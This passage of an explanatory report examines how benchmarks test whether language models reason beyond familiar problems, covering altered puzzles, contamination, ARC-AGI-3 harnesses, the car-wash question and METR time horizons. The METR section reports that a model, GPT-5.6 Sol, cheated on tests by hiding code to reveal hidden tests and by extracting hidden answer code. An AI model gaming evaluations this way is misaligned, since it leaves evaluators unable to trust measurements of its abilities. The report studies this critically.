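Salimi and colleagues recommend that future tests change one property of a problem at a time, including the number of reasoning steps it requires, while keeping the content fixed. In the card-rearranging task, researchers can do this simply by adding instructions to the list while keeping the same five cards and kinds of move. The number of required steps is then the same for every model, however much it writes.

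## Changing familiar problems and removing helpful conditions

Newman swapped two names in the river-crossing riddle, and GPT-4 failed to solve it even though the solution still took seven crossings. Researchers have since built large tests on the same idea. They keep a problem's logic but change its names, numbers or setting, then compare a model's scores on the familiar and altered versions. The score should drop if the model mostly recalls similar problems, but change little if it works out the answers.

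Other tests remove a helpful condition, such as a tool, a hint in the prompt or the model's record of its own earlier reasoning. These tests most closely match the comparison with self-driving cars.

### How to read a drop

A small drop, say from 95% to 93%, may be due to chance. A large drop on a long problem is harder to interpret, because small errors add up. Suppose disguising a familiar problem lowers a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 98%. Over 20 steps, if it corrects no mistakes, its success rate falls from 82% to 67%, although it follows the method almost as well as before. On a one-step problem, the same fall would mean the model had become much worse at the step itself.

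The kind of mistake a model makes is often more informative than the number of mistakes. GPT-4 took the goat first, which is the right opening move in the usual riddle but a mistake in the reworded one. This suggests shallow matching, because a model that was merely confused by the new wording would probably have made a variety of errors. Shallow matching is also likely if a model scores better on versions of a problem that are more common on the internet, even though every version takes the same steps.

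People need to take these tests too, because disguising a problem also confuses them. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 LessWrong post, gives the example of seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe, which has simple rules but is extremely hard to play in one's head. A drop in a model's score suggests a weakness specific to models only if people's scores fall less under the same conditions.

### Rare ciphers, invented alphabets and small kiwis

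A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "omf". Both take the same work, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet. GPT-4 did well with the shift of 13 and poorly with the shift of 12.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) had predicted this kind of result in *Embers of autoregression*. They reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better on common tasks and likely sentences, even where probability ought to be irrelevant. They tested five models on 11 tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

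| Task | Easier version | Accuracy | Harder version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | The answer is a likely sentence | 97% | The answer is an unlikely one | 53% |
| Decode a shift cipher | The answer is a likely sentence | 51% | The answer is an unlikely one | 13% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The most common variant | 42% | A rare variant | 23% |
| Encode a sentence with a shift of 13 | The sentence is a likely one | 21% | The sentence is an unlikely one | 11% |

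The pattern fits shallow matching well. Reversing a list of words takes the same number of steps whatever the words are, so GPT-4 must have been filling in plausible sentences at least part of the time. But McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. In most of the experiments they asked only for the answer, and they noted that a chain of thought can raise accuracy substantially.

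In a follow-up later in 2024, McCoy's group tested o1-preview, the early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still fell from 92% when the answer was a likely sentence to 47% when it was an unlikely one.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) gave people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 letter puzzles in both the usual alphabet and reordered ones. In the usual alphabet, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward by one. In an alphabet that begins "q d m a r t", "q d m a" would change to "q d m r", and "d m a r" to "d m a t". People still did well with the reordered alphabets, but all three models' scores fell sharply.

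Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new alphabets require the solver to count positions, which these models did badly. GPT-4 solved the puzzles about as well as people did when it could run code to do the counting. The models may therefore have identified the analogy but lacked a reliable way to find the next letter. This weakness in execution would still spoil a long chain of reasoning in which the model had to do its own counting.

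GSM-Symbolic (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, altered a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 questions into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

Adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer caused a much larger drop. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

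Adding such clauses lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from about 95% to 63%, and that of o1-preview from about 95% to 77%. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test people on the altered questions, and some people might also have assumed that a detail in a school problem was there for a reason. Still, subtracting the small kiwis looks like a habit learned from exercises in which every number is needed.

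### Blocks under other names

PlanBench, a set of planning problems from Arizona State University, includes 600 puzzles about rearranging blocks. A disguised version keeps the same rules but replaces ordinary words with unrelated ones, so that one object can "feast" another. A more extreme version uses random strings of letters and digits instead.

| Model | Ordinary blocks | Unrelated words | Random strings |
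|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 35% | Under 1% | Not reported |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Before reasoning models, this was perhaps the best evidence for the sceptics. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* noted in 2024 that larger models did better on ordinary block puzzles, but even the largest scored close to zero on disguised versions. The larger models may just have seen more block puzzles. According to the post, forecasts of human-level AI within a few years would be less plausible if models turned out to be incapable of general reasoning.

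The results for o1-preview changed his mind. In an edit to the post, he wrote that they should move people significantly toward thinking that language models are capable of general reasoning. No previous model had come close to solving half of the disguised puzzles. Since o1-preview differed from earlier models mainly in its training to reason, the improvement also suggests that writing long chains of thought helped where increasing model size alone had not.

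But o1-preview still solved only about half as many disguised puzzles as ordinary ones. It also solved less than a quarter of a separate set of ordinary puzzles with more blocks and longer solutions, so both disguise and length still affected its performance.

The disguise was arguably unfair. The same author noted in a footnote that wording such as "pain object", used as if it were a fact about a block, is unnatural in English. He thought a person would also find the version with random strings nearly incomprehensible. Invented words that behave like ordinary English ones, as in Newman's riddle, would be fairer.

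Readers found a more basic fault in Natural Plan, another planning test that the post had cited. One of its problems depended on a ten-minute trip between two parts of San Francisco, but the text didn't give that travel time. A model that fails such a problem is marked wrong for not doing something nobody could do, as with the impossible river crossings in Apple's first version.

### When the answers are already on the internet

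Contamination means that a model's training data included test problems or their solutions, so a high score may come from memory. Contamination can happen without anyone cheating, because developers collect text from across the web, where people publish and discuss tests.

OpenAI reported in a February 2026 audit that leading models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified during training. Developers had long used this set of 500 real programming problems to compare models. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

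Contamination normally raises scores, and bad tests lower them. The combination is worse because it rewards memory over skill. A model that remembers the original programmer's fix will pass a test that demands exactly that fix, while a model that finds a different, equally good solution will fail.

One remedy is to generate new problems for each test. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 tasks, using programs that draw each problem from more than 10^15 possibilities, so the chance that a model has already seen a particular problem is negligible. It also leaves out any problem whose shortest solution wouldn't fit in a model's answer, which avoids one of the objections to Apple's puzzles.

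On the hardest tasks, including Sudoku and logic grids, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56%. That figure does not show how much models rely on memory elsewhere, because these problems are harder as well as newer. To find out, researchers would have to compare new and published problems of equal difficulty. Srivastava and colleagues also say their method rules out only exact copies. A model may have learned a general way to solve Sudoku from other puzzles, which they count as genuine learning.

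Removing access to tools also lowered overall accuracy, by 16.8% for GPT-5 and by 44% for its smallest version, GPT-5-nano. GPT-5 could evidently do most of the work itself, while GPT-5-nano depended heavily on programs to carry it out.

### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC tests around problems that a person can solve without special knowledge but that a model can't have memorized. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet argued that language models only seemed to reason because they had seen so many similar problems.

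Models did quite badly on the original ARC-AGI test in 2024. On its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the original, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on later levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. People can solve all of the games, while the best model at launch scored 0.50%.

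In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and to compact long histories to fit the context window. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

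Longer thinking can't explain the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness. On the games it solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. With the standard harness, the model had apparently been spending much of its effort rediscovering things it had already worked out.

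The same features had helped an earlier model. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics yet did so badly on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of one game when its reasoning was preserved and compaction was turned on. No leading model had solved any level of that game beyond the first under the official conditions.

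Removing old turns helped some models in the running-sum test. But in a game whose rules are not explained, an observation from the first level may matter on the fifth, so losing it can hurt performance.

It's debatable whether the adapter gives a model unfair help. Chollet told The Decoder that a harness is off limits if it was "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contains knowledge of the test's format. He accepts general settings available to all users if developers report them and the cost. The adapter is fair by that standard, because it contains nothing like the knowledge of the Tower of Hanoi built into MAKER. A person playing the games also remembers the previous level, so the standard harness arguably puts the model at a disadvantage.

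Whether or not the condition is fair, it matters, because the same network solved nearly everything when it could keep its earlier reasoning and much less when it had to rely on notes. A company that used Astra with a harness like the standard one would get a much less capable system than the one that scored 99.9%.

Comparisons between models must also use the same conditions. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still far higher than Sol's score. Strands Agents says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but that result has not been verified.

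Astra turned what it saw into logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's tests. This doesn't look like reciting a remembered solution, especially since the scored games aren't public. Developers can train models on the public games, though, so the genre was not entirely new. The games also have fixed rules and let the player see at once what each action does. The results therefore show that models can now cope with some kinds of unfamiliarity, but not necessarily with all the kinds Marcus had in mind when he wrote about roads.

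### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a one-line question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Four chat assistants recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

The question takes one step of reasoning and works like Newman's altered riddle. Walking is normally the sensible way to cover 50 metres, and the models gave that answer.

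In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model the question ten times through Opper, a company that sells access to many models. The models had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and give a reason. Only five chose "drive" every time, among them Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 33 never chose it, and GPT-5 chose it seven times out of ten.

When 10,000 people answered the same question, 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. They had only to click one of two buttons and probably had little reason to think hard. GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person in that survey, but most of the models were much worse.

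Some of the explanations were stranger than the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense because an automatic wash needs the car, but chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" in an initial trial because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It gave the same argument in the next ten trials but concluded each time that one should walk.

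Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* that the models that failed were typically small or had thinking switched off. That explains some of the results. One version of Grok-4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice out of ten, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right all ten times.

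A model that correctly answers "drive" may just favour driving, rather than having accounted for the need to bring the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this by removing that need. In their version, the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so walking is the right answer. A model that answered "drive" because the car was needed should change its answer, while one that always favours driving will get this version wrong.

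The researchers wrote 100 such pairs, each with a minimal change of wording. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. They included a pair only if human raters agreed on the right answer to both versions. The table gives results for five of the ten models.

| Answered by | Right when the requirement applied | Right when it did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 94% |
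| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 70% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 93% |

All ten models made more mistakes when there was no hidden requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a requirement, but it often acted as if one existed when it didn't. The strongest models usually made this second error, rather than the better-known one of missing a requirement. The human figures are somewhat too favourable, because they come from the same ratings that determined which pairs went into the test.

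The original mistake persisted mainly in questions where an object has to be at the destination. Across all models, 73% of answers to these questions were correct, compared with 92% to 100% for questions with other hidden requirements. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues concluded that leading models hadn't solved the car-wash problem. They ran their tests in July 2026, but the newest OpenAI model they tested, GPT-5.4, was no longer the company's latest.

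They also tested how distance affected the answers of seven open models. For each distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, they compared the probability of "walk" with that of "drive", once for washing the car and once for getting coffee. Washing the car requires having it there, so distance should have made no difference to the first question. But in every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both errands, and the need for the car only made driving somewhat more likely at every distance. The six models that wrongly preferred walking at short distances switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. This part of the study measured immediate answers without a chain of thought, so it can't show how distance would have affected the same models' answers after reasoning.

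Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, reported much worse results on 1,145 harder questions. Each asks for a plan that can't work, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, and includes numbers that could distract a model into calculating. To pass, a model has to spot the problem and decline to make the plan. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, passed 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time.

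These scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong model had got wrong. The pass mark is also strict. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the problem but went along with the request in 13.5% of cases, which may partly reflect a habit of doing what users ask. In another 31.1%, it carried out the task without mentioning the problem.

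Adding more irrelevant numbers made the models fail more often. When the researchers later asked for the relevant fact without the misleading task, the models could usually supply it. They could state that a flame needs air, for example, but did not use that fact while calculating.

Newer models do better on the original question. In later tests on Opper, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 answered "drive" to a reworded version. Claude Opus 4.8 also got the question right, but GPT-5.5 recommended walking, according to another Opper page. Each of these results is a single answer, and the question is now so famous that models may have seen it in training. Claude Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question". The tyre question and others like it are therefore better evidence. Neither Li's group nor Wu's tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so their results can't show whether the most recent models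 still make this mistake on unfamiliar questions.

The wording around the question also has a large effect. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model never chose driving when given only the question. Details about the car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30%. An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%, and combining this instruction with the details and a role description raised it to 100%. Stating the goal before answering helped the model more than extra facts did.

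The gain came from a single model and 20 trials, so it may not carry over to other questions. When Li and colleagues tried similar instructions on four models, only one of 12 comparisons showed a reliable improvement, and it was small. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it include nonexistent requirements more often and didn't help it find the real ones.

The instruction also worked far less often in a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving in all 100 trials when given the instruction alone. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt written for a commercial product, the model succeeded in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another. Long tasks fill the context with much more unrelated text, so a hint that works on a single question may not help a model notice the same kind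 of requirement hours into a job.

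## Measuring the longest task a model completes

Researchers can count the moves in a puzzle, but debugging a program has no fixed number of steps, since one programmer may take three and another thirty. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, therefore measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. The sceptics of 2023 expected models to do well on short tasks and fail on long ones, so the time horizon is more direct evidence about their claim than most exam scores are.

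### From timed people to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR's enlarged set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and software can check the result.

METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, using the same instructions and tools as the models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a slow attempt raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average.

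The model then attempts every task in six separate runs, through a harness that gives it tools and limits its tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If h is two hours and β is 1, the curve gives a success rate of 80% on half-hour tasks, 67% on one-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks.

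A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

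METR also tries to exclude work that someone could split into independent parts. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that the programmer can understand only by knowing what they have already tried. This is closer to a long chain of reasoning than the Tower of Hanoi is, although we can't tell the number of steps from the number of human hours. The UK's AI Security Institute does count steps in one of its tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network.

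### The rise since GPT-4

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

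The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the update that METR (2026) published in January. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The value for Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore have dropped to about 4 hours 16 minutes. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

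An increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours over about three years is a little over eight doublings, or one every four to five months. Even allowing for large errors, this growth is hard to reconcile with the strongest claim from 2023, that models could complete only a few familiar steps.

The exact speed of growth is much less certain. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although both estimates used mostly the same models. METR had also moved to different testing software, but it attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to chance.

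The same proportional increase in human time may also be harder for models to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within this easier range. The later gains were harder to achieve than they look on METR's chart.

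In November 2026, METR added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Models' abilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did less well on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

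### What the measure leaves out

In the January set, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little to show where its abilities ended. Its interval therefore runs from five to 66 hours.

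The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can therefore learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. Software scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences.

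A model that can finish a day's worth of well-defined programming can do something GPT-4 could not, so Witkin goes too far if he means that the chart shows nothing of substance. But METR agrees that the tidiness of the tasks matters. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

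Companies have begun to publish figures on their own projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. So in October 2026, the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's real research was no longer than the one METR had measured for GPT-5 on cleaner tasks. GPT-5 had been released more than a year earlier.

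Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. METR-style estimates for current models are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam concludes from such figures that benchmarks wildly exaggerate what models can do.

However, those longer estimates are extrapolations from a general index of AI capability, not METR measurements. The two measures of task length also differ because METR's contractors start without the background knowledge that employees have. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves a threefold or fourfold difference, which is consistent with AI working best when the goal is clear and the answer is easy to check.

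Cheating also complicates the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tried with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

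| How METR treated the cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 h |
| By discarding those runs | 71 h (interval 13 to 11,400 h) |
| As success | Over 270 h |

R&D World reports all three figures and adds that METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual rule would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Counting the cheating as success makes the horizon about 24 times longer. That number is surely too high, because finding a hidden answer doesn't show that a model could have done weeks of work to reach it. But the usual rule's 11.3 hours may be too low, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the loopholes. Discarding the runs removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which makes the interval very wide.

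### A constant risk of failure

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple connection between the 50% and 80% horizons. Ord suggested that each model has a roughly constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task given no failure so far, when tasks are measured by the time a person would need. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance.

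Under this rule, a model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. It is the p^n model again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. The length that a model completes with probability p is

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80%, this gives 0.322h, or about a third of the 50% horizon. For 90% the result is about a seventh, and for 99% about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about four years after.

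Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable number. He did not test the fit formally and called the results only suggestive. If the curve is right, a long task consists of many parts that must all succeed, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

METR's measured 80% horizons allow a simple check. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a LessWrong comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. All values in this table come from METR's earlier set of tasks, so they differ slightly from those above.

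| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the rate is constant | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The rule works acceptably for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord had data for, but badly for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 failed more often than expected on fairly short tasks and less often than expected on long ones.

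Part of this mismatch may come from the curve fitting. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, analysed METR's published runs with different weights and got a 50% horizon of only 132 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would then be 42 minutes. Zhao's fitted curve gives about 33, which is still lower than predicted, but by much less.

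### Falling risk, or a mixture of tasks

Two writers proposed in early 2026 that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. In January, Fergus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when things fail. Its shape parameter is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. Zhao reports that Hamilton found a shape parameter between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

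Suppose a model completes half of all one-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, it would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. That figure would be 27% with a shape parameter of 0.9, 35% with 0.6, and 41% with the human value.

Ord agreed in February. He gave up his earlier hypothesis and wrote that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". OpenAI's later figures show the same pattern. Its agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%.

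A falling hazard would be good news for long chains of reasoning. An agent that had got through the first hours of a project would be less likely to fail in the next hour, perhaps because it had understood the problem by then. Sinha and colleagues saw the opposite in their running sum, where models that answered directly made mistakes more often as the run went on.

Zhao replied in November that METR's curves can't support this conclusion because they compare short tasks with different, longer tasks and don't show how the risk of failure changes during any one task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the risk during each task stays constant.

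The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 can illustrate this. Suppose that 60% of tasks at every length are easy for the model, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 29 minutes. Suppose also that both hazard rates are constant.

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | If all tasks had one constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 min | 98% | 52% | 80% | 94% |
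| 1 h | 96% | 24% | 67% | 87% |
| 2 h | 93% | 6% | 58% | 75% |
| 4 h 49 min | 83% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 h 38 min | 69% | 0% | 41% | 25% |
| 18 h | 50% | 0% | 30% | 8% |

The mixture reproduces both of METR's measurements, 80% success at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes. Overall success falls by a third over the first hour, mostly because of the hard tasks. At about five hours the model fails nearly all the hard tasks, so almost every success is on an easy one, and overall success falls slowly after that. A reader who saw only the column for all tasks would think the model became less likely to fail as it worked.

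Zhao proves more generally that some mixture of constant failure rates gives exactly METR's type of curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is less than a tenth. Under a somewhat stricter model of how tasks differ, even failure rates that rise during every task can produce such a curve.

Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025. He also found that people's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. People completed about half of the tasks at 90 minutes and more than 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate predicts about 6%. People may be better than models at repairing mistakes, but the sample also mixed people of different ability, which has the same effect as mixing tasks.

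Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for models. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which would be very unlikely if all of them were equally hard. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Similar clustering of failures helped agents complete more of the long chains in APIFlow-Bench than the p^n model predicted.

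### What repeated runs suggest

Having the model do the same task twice can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, the model is as likely to succeed in both runs as in a single run of a task that is twice as long and otherwise equally difficult. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a task of 4 hours 49 minutes both succeed is 0.6 × 0.83² + 0.4 × 0.001², or 41%, the same as the table gives for a single run at 9 hours 38 minutes.

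If the hazard fell during a task, the second half of the longer task would be safer than the first. One run of double the length would then carry less risk than two runs of the shorter task, so the longer task would have to be more than twice as long to carry the same risk as the two runs. If the hazard rose, a task less than twice as long would carry that risk.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. The length was not clearly more than double in any of the main analyses, so they gave no evidence that the hazard falls. Zhao points out that this doesn't rule out a falling hazard.

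For the five strongest models on METR's earlier set of tasks, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the matching length was only about 1.2 to 1.35 times the original, and the upper ends of the confidence intervals were below 2. An agent therefore appears to become more likely to fail the further it gets into a task, as it would if errors compounded.

The result depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. One is that repeated runs of a task are independent. If a server fault spoils all the runs that start together, their outcomes will match for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches, separated by gaps of more than an hour, but other causes of matching outcomes could remain. The mixture of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, which is doubtful because METR took its short and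 long tasks from different collections. Finally, the type of curve METR used must describe the average success rate correctly.

Drawing any conclusion about what happens during a task requires a further assumption, that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that goes on for longer. But the four-hour task may be harder from the first minute because it requires a better design or rarer knowledge. The same numbers would then be evidence only that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a human needs, and the agent's risk of failure might not rise at all as it works.

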